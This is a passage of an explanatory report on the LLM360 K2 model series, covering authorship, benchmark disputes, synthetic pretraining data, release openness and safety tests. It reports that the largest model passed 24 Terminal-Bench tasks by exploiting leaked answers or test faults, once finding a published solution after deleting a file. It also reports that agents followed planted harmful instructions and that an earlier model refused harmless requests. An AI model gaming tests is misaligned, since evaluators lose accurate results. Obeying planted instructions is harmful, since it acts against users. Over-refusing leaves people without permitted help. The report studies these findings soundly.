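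The K2-Horizon paper also marks workstream leads. Mikhail Yurochkin led the data work for pretraining and for mid-training, a shorter stage that uses more carefully chosen text. Xuezhe Ma and Alexander Moreno led pretraining engineering. Each group's names are supposed to be listed alphabetically, but Ma and Moreno come last in theirs, after Shicheng Wen. Three other lists also end with a name out of order, so Yurochkin probably led post-training data, Rupesh Kumar Srivastava post-training engineering, and Haonan Li inference.

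John Maggs and Hector Ren managed both projects. Ren is a different person from Liu, who also goes by Hector.

The core group grew from 23 people for K2-V2 to 77 for K2-Horizon, and 22 of the original 23 stayed. At least 12 of the 28 people who wrote the 2023 LLM360 paper were core contributors to K2-Horizon almost three years later, including Bowen Tan, Liping Tang and Hongyi Wang. The 12 also include five of the paper's nine Petuum authors: Liu, Yuqi Wang, Suqi Sun, Omkar Pangarkar and Richard Fan. Yurochkin and Moreno are newer. Neither co-wrote the K2-65B paper, but both co-wrote the K2 Think paper in September 2025.

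### K2 Think

K2 Think is the only model in the series built on a base model that the team did not pretrain. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further to reason. They chose it partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, which made it a good test of their own methods.

Zhoujun Cheng is listed first only because the six core contributors come first, in alphabetical order. Liu and Xing are the last two of the 31 authors. The paper's contacts are Xing, Liu and Taylor Killian, who is also a core contributor. Killian is therefore the most likely day-to-day lead, although being listed as a contact is weak evidence.

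The team first fine-tuned the Qwen model on an existing collection of worked solutions. It then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on nearly 92,000 problems whose answers a program could check. Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's score on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, by only about 5%. Applying it directly to the Qwen model raised the score by nearly 40%, though that version still scored much lower than the fine-tuned one. Cheng and colleagues suspected that heavy fine-tuning had left the model less able to explore other ways of solving a problem.

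When K2 Think answers a question, a second model writes a plan, K2 Think produces three answers, and an outside model compares them in pairs to pick the best.

At the launch, MBZUAI (2025) said K2 Think "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger". Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed the comparison in a blog post. They reported that about half the problems in the largest of the four mathematics tests also appeared in the training data. They also objected that K2 Think had a helper model and three attempts while its rivals had neither, and that the team had run some rivals at weaker settings.

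The paper confirms part of this. It describes the helper models, and its headline score pools the questions from all four tests, so the largest test counts most. Extra attempts are a legitimate way to improve a product, but they make it hard to support the main claim, that the result came from a small model. The overlap with the training data is more serious because it casts doubt on the scores themselves.

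K2 Think also did not meet the team's own definition of openness, because Alibaba has not released Qwen's training data. The K2-V2 paper nevertheless mentions K2 Think in a passage on "360-Open-Source LLMs".

The team fixed this in K2 Think V2 by building on its own 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2. It called K2-V2 the strongest fully open model and ranked it ahead of Qwen2.5-72B. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), published on 27 January, called the new version the institute's "first fully sovereign reasoning model". The press release, MBZUAI (2026), described it as the first K2 Think to be open "from end-to-end". Changing the base model resolved the question about Qwen but did not address whether the testing was fair.

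### K2-Horizon and its rivals

The smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, was trained on 5 trillion tokens, the largest on 15 trillion, and the other four on 22 trillion each. The largest has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion of them for each token, so it takes less compute to run than its size suggests.

The team designed the models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. It trained five copies of the largest model by reinforcement learning, each on a different kind of work, such as search or scientific reasoning. It then merged the copies' weights into one model, which it fine-tuned on examples.

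The paper compares the result with four open-weight models from about the same time. Toolathlon-Verified covers tasks that use several software tools, SWE-Atlas-QnA has questions about large codebases, and Terminal-Bench has command-line tasks. The other three tests are GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions; Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions in many subjects; and CritPt, which has research-level physics problems.

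| | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 375 | 753 | 428 | 975 | 550 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 65.3 | 59.9 | 53.7 | 45.5 | 34.3 |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 48.4 | 46.4 | 42.3 | 25.5 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 87.2 | 86.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 28.4 |
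| CritPt | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 |

The team correctly reports that its model comes first or second on most agent and coding tests. But GLM-5.2, which has twice as many parameters, scored higher on 14 of the 17 measures the paper reports for both models. The team names expert science as its model's main weakness. The model came second on CritPt, with less than half of GLM-5.2's score.

The smaller models' results vary more. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 62.6 on Terminal-Bench, far below the 79.8 of the slightly smaller Qwen3.8 27B. But the 7-billion-parameter model solved 72.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, while the best of its three similar-sized rivals solved 50.8%. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also led its group, with 65.6% against 41.2% for the next best.

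This time the team checked its own results for flaws by having another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review the largest model's 500 successful attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 24 for exploiting leaked answers or faults in the tests. In one, the model accidentally deleted a file it was supposed to recover, then found the benchmark's published solution online. Counting the 24 as failures lowers the score from 70.2% to 66.9%. That is still above MiniMax M3's score, but the team audited only its own model.

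### From natural to synthetic text

For K2-V2, the team had been "conservative" about synthetic text (text written by a language model). It wanted pretraining to reflect how people write, and thought synthetic text worked best when it was based on existing documents. It did include about 950 billion words of questions and answers that a small model wrote from the documents in TxT360.

Less than a year later, about 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens were synthetic, nearly half of the 22 trillion used for four of the models. The team wanted more of the kinds of text that are rare on the web, especially step-by-step reasoning, which K2-V2 was not trained on until mid-training. They suspected that a model would gain more from later training if it was trained on a wider range of reasoning from the start.

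The main difficulty was variety, because a model that writes many exercises soon repeats itself. For programming, the team combined 1,304 known algorithms and data structures with random pieces of real code and a large set of options, such as difficulty and field of use. This gave 259 million tasks. Even tasks on the same concept shared only about 1% of their five-word sequences on average. The model that wrote the tasks still ended 73% of them with "Good luck!", and the team removed the phrase.

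The team did not check most of this text for correctness. It argues that each token is a separate training example, so a long solution containing "2+2=5" still has thousands of useful examples that would be wasted if the whole solution were discarded. This argument is persuasive for occasional errors but weaker for mistakes that the model generating the text makes consistently, since those would recur across millions of documents and look like facts.

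The team believes that new and varied data, mostly synthetic, brought its largest gains. Tuning the proportions of the data mattered less, with a predicted gap of about two points between the best and worst of three mixes at 32 billion parameters. A comparison with K2-V2 can't confirm the benefit of synthetic text, because the team also changed the models' design and later training. The team also sees room for better data. Programs generated over 80% of the mathematics problems from templates, and many of the longest solutions were attempts to determine whether a large number was prime.

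The change also complicates the team's scientific case for openness, which is that access to training data lets outsiders trace a model's abilities to their source. Much of K2-Horizon's synthetic text comes from Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose developers have not released their training data. Researchers can read the synthetic text but can't trace it back to the data used to train those two models.

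### How much the team has released

On 4 September 2026, the day after the launch, Cornelißen found that the training data was missing, as were the largest model's intermediate checkpoints and training code. The largest model's page listed its checkpoints and code as coming later, while the 7-billion-parameter model's page listed its own as already public. All six models had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

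The paper's November inventory is much fuller, with links to 380 checkpoints from all six models, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The 21.6 terabytes of data are all for pretraining, and their five collections cover web text, mathematics, code, instructions and examples of behaviour such as planning. The list has no separate entry for the multilingual text or for the public datasets that the team added, so anyone rebuilding the full mix may need to get some of it from the original publishers.

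The larger gap is the data for the later training stages, which outsiders would have to regenerate. The team's software relied mainly on two outside models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, for the final fine-tuning. K2-Horizon is less open in this respect than K2-V2, for which the team published a mid-training dataset and a fine-tuning dataset.

The missing data matters because much of the largest model's skill as an agent came late in training. Its Terminal-Bench score was 37.8% after mid-training, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and merging, and 70.2% after fine-tuning. The team traced part of the improvement to specific examples. Before fine-tuning, the model often kept sending commands to a terminal that had stopped responding. In the fine-tuning data, the agent waited in 70.1% of such situations, but it never waited in the 446 found in the comparable mid-training data. Full openness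 should let outsiders check this kind of explanation, but they don't have the original examples.

K2-Horizon is therefore much more open than an open-weight release, and its pretraining is unusually easy to inspect. But it does not yet fully meet the team's standard, which includes releasing the training data for every stage.

### Safety in chat and as an agent

In the chat tests, K2-Horizon's largest model and K2-V2 had the same average score, 0.901 out of 1. K2-V2 was somewhat better at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards, but it often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. K2-Horizon refused fewer of these, though it still turned down about half of the prompts in two of the hardest sets.

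The team wrote separate tests about the United Arab Emirates, including leading questions about the country's institutions. K2-Horizon declined to answer 12% of them, compared with 29.5% for K2-V2.

The results for agents are more worrying. The team gave four models the same 311 tasks, 254 malicious and 57 harmless, in isolated test environments. For most of the malicious tasks, an AI judge read everything the agent had done and rated the harm from 0 to 3, where 2 or more meant usable help. People reviewed the 20 tasks in which a user worked towards harm over several turns.

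| | K2-Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable help: all 254 malicious tasks | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| No usable help: 194 direct requests | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| No usable help: 40 tasks with planted instructions | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

K2-Horizon withheld usable help in about 148 of the 254 malicious tasks, and GLM-5.2 in about 182. All four models did worst, or nearly worst, when someone had planted harmful instructions in material the agent read during an innocent task. K2-Horizon fully refused only one of these 40 tasks.

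The team concluded that the model recognises dangerous words better than dangerous actions. It fully refused 84.3% of direct requests in a general category where the harm was explicit, close to GLM-5.2's rate. But it refused only 30% of malicious tasks involving files, compared with 85% for GLM-5.2. Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. The 32-billion-parameter model gave no usable help in 59.1% of malicious tasks, about the same as the largest model. It also completed far fewer harmless tasks, so some of its apparent caution was probably an inability to do the work.

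The team advises users to keep a person in charge of consequential actions and to limit what the agents can do with files and code. It says the results do not support unattended use of any model in the family. Real attacks could succeed more often than the tested ones, because the tests used fixed prompts and no attacker adjusted to the model's defences. The team did not test whether the models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or how well they deceive and persuade people.

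### Does releasing the models add risk?

In the K2-65B paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledged the risks of open models but argued that theirs added none, especially since better open-weight models such as Llama 3 already existed. They also said that researchers need open models of this size to study safety. The first argument was reasonable for K2-65B, which only matched the older Llama 2 70B, so anyone looking for a capable model to misuse had little reason to choose it.

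It still partly holds for the largest K2-Horizon model, since GLM-5.2 is stronger on most tests, and for the 32-billion-parameter model, which trails Qwen3.8 27B. It fails for the 7-billion and 3.7-billion-parameter models. If they lead similar-sized rivals in software work by more than 20 points, as the team reports, they give people with ordinary computers an ability that those rivals did not. Most of that software work is useful, but the team can't claim a clear lead and also say the models don't change what people can do.

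The argument also covers only "the final model". The team now publishes its training software, data pipelines and checkpoints from every stage, which could help others build capable models of their own. That is the purpose of LLM360, and the releases also help safety researchers. For example, tests of all six sizes showed that larger models handle malicious tasks no better, and outsiders can now look for the cause in the checkpoints.

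A comparison of capability also doesn't account for how readily each model helps. GLM-5.2 is more capable, but it withheld usable help more often. The team has no test results to make the comparison for weapons.
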